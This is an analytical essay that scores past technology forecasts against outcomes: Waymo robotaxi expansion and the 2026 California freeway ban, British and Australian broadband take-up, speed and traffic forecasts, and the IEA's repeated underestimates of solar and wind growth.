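Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. Fortune put Waymo's national total at more than half a million a week in November. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had reached 14 cities by September. Other counts range from 13 to 15 operating areas, probably because reporters group neighbouring cities differently.

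In its own analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. But on 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. Rare, difficult situations such as construction zones can delay deployment long after a successful demonstration. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It had offered them in only five areas, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway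 operations of its self-driving cars*, and had already paused them for more than two months earlier in the year.

Oliver Wyman's *Autonomous Driving* (2015) predicted driverless highway operation by 2025. Waymo first took members of the public onto freeways in November 2025, so the forecast was right with a few weeks to spare. Scoring it a year later would have given a different result, because the freeway ban had taken Waymo passengers off every American freeway.

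China is the other large market, with more than 250,000 commercial robotaxi rides a week, compared with more than 450,000 in the United States, according to McKinsey's 2025 survey article.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Due | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxx, August 2016, in BuzzFeed News | People can get into an autonomous car | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | None |
| Foxx, November 2016, in Warren | Driverless cars across the country | 2021 | About 14 cities in 2026 | At least 5 |
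| British budget, 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on the roads | 2021 | Authorising law passed in 2024 | At least 3 |
| McKinsey survey, 2021 | Level 4 highway driving in private cars | 2024–25 | Level 3 at most in 2025 | At least 1 |
| Foxx, 2015, in Driverless Future | Driverless cars in use everywhere in the world | 2025 | Mostly some US and Chinese cities | At least 1 |
| Oliver Wyman, 2015 | Driverless operation on highways | 2025 | Began late 2025, paused November 2026 | None, then withdrawn |
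| BCG, 2015 | 600,000 fully autonomous cars sold | 2025 | A few thousand robotaxis | About 7, if insiders are right about private cars |

The last entry uses McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which insiders expected private cars to drive themselves around cities from 2032.

### The share of miles driven without a driver

BCG's forecast for 2030 is not yet due, but its progress can be measured. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reported 271.3 million by the end of June. The difference is 50.7 million miles in three months. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 825 billion in a quarter:

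50.7 million ÷ 825 billion = 0.006%

That is about one mile in 16,000. BCG's forecast was for passenger miles, however, and 41.1% of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard. If the rate was the same elsewhere, and robotaxis carried as many people per trip as other cars, the share of passenger miles was about 0.0036%.

The share must grow almost 7,000-fold to reach 25% in 2030, which means nearly 13 doublings in four years, or one about every four months. Including other companies' cars would raise the starting share, and Waymo's published mileage may leave out some newer cities, but even a starting share ten times higher would save only three or four doublings.

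### Wrong, or only early?

Defenders of the old forecasts say the predictions were right about the direction but five to ten years early. Foxx's forecast for 2021 supports this view, since a commuter in San Francisco or Phoenix can now do what he described, five years after he expected it.

If BCG's forecast for the share of travel was five to ten years early, as this defence holds, driverless fleets will reach 25% of passenger miles between 2035 and 2040. Their share would have to double every 9 to 13 months. Waymo's California mileage nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace the share would reach 25% in about 2039, nine years late. But much of the extra mileage was driven without passengers, and rides in September were up only 50% on the year before. At 50% a year, the share would reach 25% in 2048, eighteen years late. New cities could make the national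 total grow faster than California's, though growth rates usually fall as a service gets bigger. On current figures, a delay of only five to ten years is therefore possible but optimistic.

The other reading is that the forecasters imagined the wrong product. BCG in 2015 and McKinsey in 2016 mostly counted cars that carmakers would sell to private buyers, and BCG expected owners of premium cars to buy them first. Instead, a technology company introduced a taxi service within city limits. In McKinsey's latest survey, 49% of insiders expected the mass market for private cars in 2035 to centre on advanced driver assistance, and only 39% expected Level 3 or higher, down from 52% two years earlier. Calling the 2015 sales forecasts "early" assumes that private driverless cars will eventually reach a mass market, and the people building them have become less sure of that.

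In 2017, BCG correctly expected shared fleets, but it assumed that a car would carry passengers for 80% of its miles. In California, the figure was 52% in the third quarter of 2026. All else equal, this would raise the cost of each passenger mile by about half, from BCG's 55 to 70 cents to between 84 cents and $1.07. That is still less than BCG's figure of $1.22 for a private car in the largest cities, but more than its figure of 79 cents elsewhere. If cars keep driving this many miles empty, fleets may do well in the centres of big cities but never reach 25% of the country's travel.

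Newer forecasts avoid these problems partly by predicting less. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* and the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecast robotaxis "in large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. Waymo alone operates in about 14 cities, so the lower end looks achievable. But the forecast does not define "large numbers", so a city could count whether robotaxis carry 1% of its travel or half. Even if the forecast is correct, planners cannot use it to estimate how many parking spaces or bus routes those cities will need.

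## Broadband forecasts

Regulators have counted broadband lines for more than twenty years, so broadband forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about driverless cars. Broadband is an always-on internet connection, many times faster than the dial-up it replaced. Forecasters have predicted how many homes would subscribe, how many could subscribe, how fast a connection each home would need (in megabits per second, or Mbps) and how much data the networks would carry. They mostly underestimated subscriptions, but their traffic forecasts were first far too high and later somewhat too low, so the record shows no consistent bias in either direction.

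### Take-up

Early forecasts of take-up are hard to score because nobody knew what the product would be. Frontier Economics' *Future benefits of broadband networks*, a consultancy's review for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, quotes a 1994 article from another consultancy, Arthur D. Little. Pessimists then expected 20 million American homes to join "some version of the information superhighway" by 2000, and Arthur D. Little predicted that fewer than half of those would be fully connected. Frontier compares this with the 44 million households (42%) that had internet access in 2000, more than four times the forecast. But most of those homes used a dial-up modem on an ordinary phone line, and only about 5 million, or 5% of all households, had broadband. If the superhighway meant fast new lines, a forecast of just under 10 million was nearly double the outcome.

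The 5% figure comes from the forecasting firm Technology Futures. *Market Forecast* (2002) reports the firm's finding that American take-up passed 10% at the end of 2001. This was higher than the baseline the firm had published in 2000, but lower than many other analysts had forecast.

In December 2007 the research company Forrester predicted that broadband take-up in Western Europe would rise from 44% of homes to 71% by the end of 2013 (MarkJ, 2007, *Forrester Predicts Broadband Uptake Surge*). At that pace, the region would have reached 80% by the end of 2015. Britain was approaching 90% by then, which suggests that the forecast was somewhat low, at least for Britain. But Britain had one of the highest rates among comparable countries, so its figure doesn't show whether the forecast was too low for the whole region.

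Forecasting became easier once most homes were connected. In 2013 the analysts Point Topic cut their forecast of British broadband lines at the end of 2016 from just under 26 million to 23.88 million, blaming squeezed household incomes and delays in building subsidised networks (ISPreview, *Broadband Enabled UK Homes Forecast Shrinks by 2 Million for 2016*, 2013). Britain had about 27 million households and take-up near 90%, so both figures were probably within about a tenth of the outcome. Forecasts for the newer, faster lines varied much more. ISPreview's *UK Superfast Broadband Take-Up Expected to Skyrocket by 2020* (2013) lists three forecasts for the end of 2017, of 13 million, 13.3 million and 17.4 million lines. The highest was a third above the lowest, even though the date was less than five years away.

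### Britain's rural contracts

The largest well-documented error concerned rural homes in Britain. In 2010 the government announced subsidies for "superfast" broadband in places where no company planned to build it. Each bidder had to forecast its costs and how many homes would subscribe, and the government paid the difference between the return the company expected and the return it needed.

This made the subsidy depend heavily on the take-up forecast. Suppose a network that passes 10,000 homes costs £5 million, and each subscriber is worth £500 to the company. If 21% of homes subscribe, the subscribers are worth £1.05 million, which leaves a gap of £3.95 million. If 60% subscribe, they are worth £3 million and the gap is £2 million.

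The companies made these forecasts, but public bodies used them to set the payments. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Superfast Broadband evaluation synthesis report* compares them with the results, measuring take-up as a share of the premises upgraded:

| Phase of the programme | Peak take-up that bidders expected | Take-up in 2019–20 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 60% | 0.35 |
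| 2 | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 52% | 17% | Too early to score |

The first two ratios flatter the bidders, because they had forecast a peak and take-up was still rising.

Bidders for broadband subsidies could gain by forecasting few users, whereas sponsors of the rail projects that Flyvbjerg studied gained by forecasting many. Ipsos MORI's *State aid evaluation of the UK National Broadband Scheme* (2020) explains that a low forecast increased the subsidy and protected the company if the network failed commercially. Competition would have discouraged low forecasts, since a rival could ask for less money, but BT was the only bidder for most Phase 1 contracts. Ipsos MORI could not tell whether bidders had been unduly cautious in Phase 1, because it had no figures for take-up on networks built without subsidy. The Phase 2 forecasts were harder to justify, because when the government awarded those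 contracts, take-up in Phase 1 areas had already reached roughly the 35% that bidders expected as a peak.

The contracts limited the public cost of underestimating take-up by requiring companies to return part of the subsidy if take-up beat the forecast. By December 2016 BT was returning £442 million, £292 million for high take-up and the rest for cost savings, according to ISPreview (2016). The department's evaluation put the programme's gross public cost at £1.3 billion by March 2019, with more than £500 million of that expected to be recovered. ISPreview (2022) estimated that BT might eventually return about £800 million for take-up alone.

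Ipsos MORI examined 28 completed Phase 1 contracts and expected their net cost to fall from £280 million to £38 million. It calculated that eight of them would have been profitable enough without any subsidy. Taxpayers would therefore recover most of the money the bad forecasts had cost them, though they could not spend it elsewhere in the meantime.

### Coverage

National broadband plans usually set targets for coverage, which test delivery more than prediction. Britain's targets were close to what happened. The government first aimed for 90% of premises to have superfast broadband by 2015, and by late 2013 it expected to reach 88% that December. The official evaluation gives the deadline as early 2016, which made the target slightly easier. According to ISPreview (2020), Britain met its next target, 95% by the end of 2017, on time. Coverage had passed 97% by 2022.

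This result is less impressive if coverage means access to superfast speeds rather than a suitable type of line. In the areas that received subsidies, 95% of premises had a suitable line by 2019, but only a little over 80% could get superfast speeds. Many of the new networks ran optical fibre to a street cabinet and used the old copper phone line from there, and copper gets slower with distance. The evaluation also estimated that, without the programme, 39% to 57% of the upgraded premises would still have lacked superfast broadband in September 2019, while private companies would have reached the rest.

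In April 2009 Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, promised a National Broadband Network (NBN) that would bring fibre to 93% of premises within eight years for A$43 billion, as Wright (2026), a critic of the project, recounts. A new government took office in 2013 and abandoned that target, choosing a cheaper design that reused copper and cable lines for many homes. Australia's failure to meet the original target therefore mainly reflects a change of policy.

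The US National Broadband Plan of 2010 set a goal of giving 100 million homes "affordable access" to download speeds of 100 Mbps by 2020. The number of homes that could get a fast line isn't enough to judge whether the country met this goal, because it doesn't show how many could afford one. A simpler American forecast, published in 2019 in a study by the Fiber Broadband Association, an industry group, was fairly accurate. It predicted that fibre would reach half of homes by 2025. The group's figure for the actual share in 2025 was 56.5%, according to ISE Magazine's *How did Broadband Predictions for 2025 Turn Out?* (2025), which gives an error ratio of 0.88.

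High coverage does not guarantee high take-up. Very fast broadband was available to 80% of Japanese households by 2008, but Frontier found that Japan's broadband take-up in 2013 was only about average for rich countries and well below Britain's.

### Speed needed and speed bought

Australia's change of plan led to a dispute about how much speed people need. Fibre to the home can carry far more than 100 Mbps, while fibre to a street cabinet is cheaper but slower. In 2014 a panel chaired by Mike Vertigan, a former head of Victoria's treasury, published a cost-benefit analysis of the options. The British consultancy Communications Chambers forecast demand for the analysis, predicting that by 2023 the median household would need 15 Mbps and the top 5% would need at least 43 Mbps.

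Robert Kenny, the firm's co-founder, defended these figures in InvestSMART's *Coalition's NBN speed forecasts are on the right track* (2014). The method was to add up the bandwidth needed for what people in a home might do at once. Two people each watching high-definition television, browsing the web and making a video call would together need just over 14 Mbps in 2023, partly because video compression would improve. Most Australian households have only one or two people.

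The forecast also depends on how much waiting people will tolerate. In a similar British forecast, of 19 Mbps by 2023, the firm ignored the four busiest minutes of each month. Advanced Television's *Average UK household needs 19 Mbps by 2023* (2013) gives the example of four adults who use the internet heavily and own an ultra-high-definition television. They would need 38 Mbps in 2023 if those four minutes are ignored, and more than 50 Mbps if they are counted.

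Rodney Tucker, an Australian professor, called the Vertigan forecast "simply wrong". In The Conversation's *Broadband projections fail reality test*, he extrapolated from line speeds recorded by Ookla, a company that runs online speed tests. If speeds kept growing exponentially, heavy users would need more than 200 Mbps, which only fibre to the home could provide. Bill Morrow, chief executive of NBN Co, the company building the network, also doubted that 15 Mbps would be enough in the long term, according to Computerworld's *Vertigan broadband demand forecast leaves NBN Co CEO 'curious'* (2014).

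Kenny replied that Ookla roughly measures what a line can carry, whereas the forecast was about how much of that capacity people use. Kenny argued that Tucker's reasoning would mean a country that has built some roads must need more, whether or not anyone drives on them. Kenny added that Ookla's figures for British speeds had been on average 54% higher than the regulator's more careful measurements over three years.

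The forecast was too low compared with the speeds households had, but looks slightly high compared with a later estimate of the speeds they needed. Accenture's *Economic and social impact insight report* (2024), published by the network company, puts the average household's download speed at 53 Mbps at the end of 2022, about 3.5 times the forecast of 15 Mbps. The closest comparison for speed needed is a later model from the Australian government's communications research bureau, described in Technology Decisions' *Australians need faster broadband for video streaming*. The bureau estimated that 24 Mbps was enough for 95% of households at their busiest in 2018, and that 56 Mbps would be enough in 2028. Steady growth between those figures gives about 37 Mbps in 2023, so the forecast of 43 Mbps for the top 5% looks slightly high. But this compares one model with another, and the two could share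 the same mistake.

The speeds people buy are a poor measure of the speeds they need, because companies can change a plan's speed without consulting customers. In September 2025 the network company raised the speed of its 100 Mbps plan to 500 Mbps on fibre and cable lines, so customers on that plan got faster connections even if their use didn't change. By December this was the most popular plan among the connections that the competition regulator monitors, with an average speed of 493.7 Mbps, according to the ACCC's *nbn delivers steady performance but some consumers missing out*.

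It is also unclear whether Australians stayed on slow plans because they did not need more speed or because faster plans were too expensive. In *12 lessons from the weird, unnoticed end of Australia's bitter broadband war* (2024), the Club Troppo blog observes that most Australians still had less than 100 Mbps and hardly any complained. Budde argues in *It's high time NBN Co focused on public benefit, not profit* that high prices kept people off faster plans. *Assessing the benefits of high-speed broadband* helps to separate the two explanations with a 2022 experiment in which people chose between hypothetical plans. The amount households would pay for faster downloads had grown by 8.8% a year since 2014, after inflation, but smaller and poorer households were reluctant to pay extra for speeds much above 50 Mbps.

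This evidence favours Kenny over Tucker, though it measures willingness to pay rather than need. A direct test of need would measure homes' peak data use on lines fast enough not to limit it. Joyce (2023), speaking for the network company, which had a commercial interest in selling fibre connections, told an industry audience that households already needed more than 50 Mbps for the best experience. That claim is compatible with a median of 15 Mbps, since many homes never have several people working and watching ultra-high-definition video at once.

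### Traffic

The most damaging broadband number began as a description of current internet traffic. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department's report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues) stated, "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." Six pages later it attributed the estimate to UUNET, which ran one of the largest long-distance internet networks. AP reported the figure as the government's own.

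Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, spent years tracing the claim. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) follows it back to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a second message, *Re*, Odlyzko (2010) explains that O'Dell and a fellow executive had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's. People came to treat their remarks as a claim about how much data everyone sent.

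Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link between the United States and Switzerland's academic network grew about 20-fold (88% a year), while the link's capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year), according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*.

The difference between the claim and the truth was enormous. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year:

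2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6

Internet traffic did nearly double every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, growing about a hundredfold over the two years. But from 1997 it roughly doubled each year, as *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) pointed out six months after the government's report. Over the three years to the end of 2000, doubling every year gives growth of 8 times, while the government's figure of doubling every 100 days gives almost 2,000 times. A forecast based on that figure would have been about 250 times too high.

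Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Many people repeated the claim as a doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown that fast for six years from the end of 1994, each of the world's internet users, generously counted at 500 million, would have been receiving about 1.5 Mbps day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 0.028 Mbps and used them for less than an hour a day.

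Odlyzko's own estimates were rough, because most network companies kept their traffic data secret. His "doubling" each year could mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%. The consultancy RHK put growth at about 200% a year. Even at that rate, traffic would grow only 27-fold in three years, so the careful estimates differed from each other far less than they did from the popular figure.

Companies still relied on the popular figure. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which owned a large fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre therefore could not keep up. Odlyzko argues that such claims surely helped inflate the share prices of optical equipment makers. The Commerce Department had made the claim respectable by printing it without checking it, though it had not invented the number or predicted that the growth would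 last. The department's report also quoted experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, which was about right.

Later traffic forecasts erred in the other direction. Frontier checked the five-year forecasts that Cisco published for Western Europe from 2006 to 2010 and found that some were too low and none was much too high. The errors show no upward bias, even though Cisco sells the equipment that carries internet traffic and so had an interest in high forecasts. Cisco also misjudged what people would do online. In 2006 it expected television delivered by broadband companies to take a noticeable share of traffic by 2010, but that share almost disappeared, while file sharing and web browsing took more than forecast.

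### Do telecoms forecasts run low?

Frontier concluded from cases like Cisco's that forecasts of household demand show "a bias to under-forecasting". Its evidence from mobile phones also supports this. Forecasters in the early 1990s assumed that mobiles would remain a luxury. A 2005 forecast had mobile data overtaking voice calls in 2020, but this happened by 2009. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for the industry, reviewed a set of mobile data forecasts from 2005 and found that the outcome had exceeded even the highest.

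Third-generation (3G) mobile networks are harder to fit into this pattern. Analysts expected 3G licences to be "a licence to print money", yet four years after the launch only about 15% of British users had the service. The networks were underused until phones with large touchscreens arrived, and then demand in cities exceeded their capacity for much of the day. A forecast made in 2000 could therefore have been much too high for 2005 and too low for 2010.

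Frontier's choice of technologies also favours its conclusion. It reviewed broadband, mobile phones and personal computers, which nearly everyone in rich countries eventually bought, and forecasts for successful products tend to look low afterwards. ISE Magazine's list for 2025 includes errors in both directions. The mobile industry's research group had forecast 1.3 billion fifth-generation (5G) connections, and there were 2.25 billion, a ratio of forecast to outcome of 0.58. SpaceX had predicted more than 40 million Starlink subscribers and had about 5 million, a ratio of about 8.

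Broadband forecasts have erred in both directions, so a planner could not safely correct them all by raising or lowering them. Forecasts of take-up in rural Britain and of mobile data after 2005 were too low, while the 1998 traffic claim and the Starlink forecast were too high. Who made the forecast and what they stood to gain is a better guide, although it can also mislead, as Cisco's record shows.

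Frontier drew a more cautious lesson for its own forecasts to 2050. It published a moderate scenario, in which people do more of what they already do online, and an ambitious one with new uses such as very detailed virtual reality, and warned that neither was a limit on what might happen. Upgraded copper lines brought similar benefits to fibre in the moderate scenario, so there was no strong case for taking fibre to most homes, but fibre brought almost twice the benefits in the ambitious one. Frontier suggested that Britain might build in stages, starting where fibre was cheapest or most useful, and learn about demand along the way. But it cautioned that building too little could cost more than building too much, since a fixed network takes many years to extend.

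## Solar power and electric vehicles: the case for underestimation

Forecasts of solar power were too low for about twenty years, whereas broadband forecasts erred in both directions. The best-documented errors are in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report on long-term energy trends.

### Thirty years of outlooks

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a 2025 study in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*, is the fullest check of the IEA's forecasts. Researchers at LUT University compared every edition of the agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They separated outlook scenarios, which follow from current policy, from normative ones, which start from a goal such as limiting global warming and work out how to reach it. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report in pv magazine that the IEA greatly underestimated wind and especially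 solar power, even though its projections of total energy demand held up.

The accuracy of the demand forecasts is less impressive than it sounds. As Pielke points out, world energy use rose in almost a straight line apart from the financial crisis and the pandemic, so simply extending the line would have worked well. Solar power was also too small for errors in forecasting it to affect the total much. Even in 2025 it supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity.

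The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). The highest solar projection in the LUT study comes from the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net zero emissions by 2050, which describes a drastic transformation of the energy system. In that scenario, annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. Additions in 2025 were already 92% of the level projected for 2040.

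Hoekstra's chart of 13 editions shows that the IEA kept raising the starting point of its outlook scenarios but left the line that followed nearly flat. In the 2002 to 2010 editions, the IEA projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW of solar power in 2015. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reports that the actual figure was 50 GW, which gives error ratios of 0.02 to 0.1.

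Two later editions can be compared with 2025. *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (Breyer, 2015) gives the 2015 figures, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the 2018 figure. All the figures are from the New Policies Scenario, then the IEA's main scenario.

| Edition | Projected annual additions | GW a year | Added in 2025 (GW) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
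| 2015 | Solar, average over the projection | 34 | 605 | 0.06 |
| 2015 | Wind, average over the projection | 40 | 159 | 0.25 |
| 2018 | Solar, declining to 90 GW in 2035 | 90 to about 100 | 605 | 0.15–0.17 |

The comparison with a single year is rough because the 2015 figures are averages over several decades and may exclude panels and turbines that replace old ones. The ratios would also be closer to 1 if they compared total capacity. But the error is so large that the forecast would still be poor after accounting for either point.

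The 2018 projection was no better than the simplest benchmark, because assuming that annual additions would stay at about 100 GW gives almost the same result. Extrapolating past growth would also have been risky. *How predictable is technological progress?* did this for solar power, only as an illustration, by extending its growth of 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. On that path, its share would have been about 10% in 2025, about two and a half times the actual share. The actual share was around 4%, even when solar electricity is counted as the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce it.

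The EIA made the same kind of error as the IEA. In 2010 it projected that the United States would have about 13 GW of solar capacity in 2030, but the country reached that level in 2014, according to Green Building Advisor's *Government estimates on renewables are way off* (2015). The EIA also projected 69 GW of wind capacity in 2030, which the country reached by 2015.

### Does new policy explain the gap?

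The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, responded to the criticism in 2015 by saying that the solar projections reflected government support at the time the agency made them. "If the policies change, the numbers will change as well," he said (edie, 2015).

The best evidence for this defence comes from American wind power. Levi notes in *Why We Fail to Correctly Project Renewable Energy Growth* that wind installations fell almost to zero in each year that a federal tax credit expired. Projections that assumed the credit would lapse therefore left out, by design, the wind farms that developers built each time Congress renewed it.

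Hoekstra objects that this would require governments to introduce large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. He told pv magazine USA (*Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth?*, 2020) that many people had tried to correct for policy and still found the projections very wrong. He knew of no response from the IEA.

The IEA's own scenarios allow a rough test of how much of the error policy can explain. According to Koomey, moving from the 2018 edition's New Policies Scenario to one with much more aggressive policies roughly doubled annual solar installations by 2040. Actual installations in 2025 were about six times the New Policies figure. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling accounts for about 40% of a sixfold error. Even this is generous to the IEA, because its model took until 2040 to produce the doubling. If policy caused the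 rest of the error, the model badly underestimated the effect of policy, which is still a fault in the model.

The defence works better for wind. CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) compared old editions of the outlook with the growth that followed. From 2010 onwards, the IEA's scenario for limiting warming to 2°C matched actual wind power much better than its reference scenario did. The IEA had considered the 2°C scenario possible but unlikely.

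The IEA also publishes five-year market reports, which it does call forecasts. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found that these too showed annual additions staying roughly flat. The world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, and the IEA forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Its forecast of 825 GW in total by 2021 averages about 138 GW a year for all renewables. In 2020 solar power alone added about 135 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The agency's forecasts therefore missed in the same direction as its scenarios, so the difference between a scenario and a forecast can't explain the underestimates.

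The five-year forecasts do respond to policy. Gabbatiss (2022) calculates in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* that by December 2022 the IEA expected 76% more renewable growth than it had two years earlier. The agency attributed the latest increase to new policies and to high fossil fuel prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some of the earlier error must therefore have come from events no energy model could have predicted.

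Forecasters who were free to assume new policies also underestimated solar power. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) shows that even the most optimistic scenarios from 2007 to 2010 by Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, were too low. Greenpeace expected growth to slow to between 24% and 32% a year, but it didn't slow that much. The IEA had predicted growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, when the actual average was 38%. Differences in the growth rate compound, so over a decade capacity grows 5.7-fold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%.

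### Costs and the model

Critics also blame the IEA's cost assumptions. Breyer told Evans in 2016 that the agency overestimated the cost of building renewable plants by 20–30%. Tim Buckley of IEEFA said that the agency expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 4% a year, when 5–10% was more likely. Over ten years, costs would fall by about a third at the IEA's rate and by 40–65% at Buckley's.

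Some older assumptions were further off. In one edition, the IEA assumed that solar power built up to 2035 would need an average subsidy of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour. Energi og Klima's *Will IEA and governments be the last to discover solar PV revolution?* compares this with a 2013 auction round whose winning bidders asked for a total price of only about $0.10. With costs set that high, a model will project little solar construction without subsidies, so every increase looks like the result of a new policy.

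The contrast between wind and solar also suggests that cost assumptions may help explain the errors. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its own cost forecasts with scenarios in the database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The wind costs in the scenarios match its forecasts well, but 85% of the solar costs are above its median forecast. The IEA's capacity projections were likewise much worse for solar than for wind. The IPCC scenarios come from different models than the IEA's projections, though Creutzig says that researchers often use the IEA's scenarios to calibrate those models. The 2026 paper also compares the scenarios with forecasts rather than actual future costs.

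High cost assumptions can't be the whole explanation either. The IEA appears to have revised them for its 2016 edition, according to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, but two years later its forecast still showed annual solar installations declining. Something else in the model probably kept the solar forecasts low, perhaps the caps on wind and solar that Koomey suspects. Outsiders couldn't check, because the IEA did not publish enough of the model for anyone to rerun it with different assumptions.

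The effects of policy and cost are also hard to separate. German subsidies led people to buy more panels, which made panels cheaper, so people in countries with smaller subsidies or none bought them too. A modeller who leaves out the German subsidies will also miss some of the later, unsubsidised growth. New policy probably explains much of the forecast error for wind, but less than half of it for solar.

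### The 2025 cut

The IEA abandoned the flat line in its 2020 outlook. According to Balkan Green Energy News, Birol expected solar power to set a record every year after 2022, and the main scenario had it growing by an average of 13% a year from 2020 to 2030. That rate was still too low for the first half of the decade. Solar generation more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by an average of at least 26% a year.

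In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, and solar power accounted for more than 70% of the cut. IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* attributes the cut mainly to policy. The United States was ending tax credits early and restricting permits on federal land, and China was replacing fixed prices for renewable electricity with auctions. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) gives the reductions for solar as 140 GW in the United States and 129 GW in China. Higher forecasts for India, the Middle East and other regions offset part of these reductions.

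The new forecast had the world adding nearly 600 GW of solar power in 2025, slightly less each year from 2026 to 2028, and close to 700 GW in 2030. The 2025 figure was within about 1% of the outcome, but the IEA published it after nine months of the year had passed, so the later years are a better test of the forecast. The agency expected about 3,600 GW over the six years, an average of 600 GW a year, so it again forecast that annual additions would stay close to their latest level.

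This time there are specific reasons to expect a pause. IEA's *Renewables grow the most, followed by gas and nuclear* (2025) reports that developers installed a great deal of solar capacity in early 2025 to beat policy deadlines, including more than 92 GW in China in May alone. Some of those projects would otherwise have been built in 2026. TaiyangNews' *Renewables To Overtake Coal As Top Power Source In 2026* reports that the IEA's 2026 outlook forecasts a rise in solar generation of about 600 TWh that year, the same increase as in 2025. Full-year installation figures for 2026 will not be available until 2027, so it is too early to say whether the cut was justified.

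The IEA's long-range scenarios now allow for annual solar additions either to level off or to keep growing. In the Current Policies Scenario, additions in the power sector stay at about 540 GW a year until 2035, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of its 2025 outlook. In the Stated Policies Scenario, they rise to about 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Factory capacity is unlikely to limit growth, since in 2024 factories could have made more than twice as many panels as were installed. Electricity grids could limit it, because investment in them has lagged and operators increasingly have to reduce the output of solar and wind plants. Older editions of the outlook also treated the grid as an obstacle, but solar power now supplies enough electricity for it to be a real one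 in several countries.

### Electric vehicles

The IEA has also lowered some of its projections for electric cars. In the Stated Policies Scenario of its 2025 outlook, it reduced expected growth in advanced economies, notably the United States. The revision does not yet show that the earlier projections were wrong. If the new American figures prove right, however, the 2024 edition's were too high, and a change of policy will have caused an overestimate, just as earlier changes caused underestimates of wind power.

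Worldwide sales of electric cars rose by over 20% in 2025 to more than 20 million, about a quarter of all new cars, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Their share passes 50% by 2035 in the Stated Policies Scenario, while in the Current Policies Scenario it levels off after 2035 at around 40%. To reach those levels by 2035, the share would have to grow by an average of about 7% a year in the first scenario and 5% in the second, far below the 2025 growth in sales.

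The projections therefore resemble the old solar ones, with rapid growth up to the present and much slower growth afterwards. A slowdown is easier to defend for cars, because their share of sales can't exceed 100%, and at 20% growth a year it would reach that limit in under eight years. The 2035 figures could still be too low if growth continues for a few more years. At 20% a year, electric cars would pass half of new sales in 2029, six years before the date in the Stated Policies Scenario.

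## What large samples of technology forecasts show

Several researchers have tried to find out how accurate technology forecasts usually are by collecting dozens or hundreds of them and scoring every forecast in a collection by the same rule. Forecasts of nuclear and solar power can't show this, since they became famous because they were wrong.

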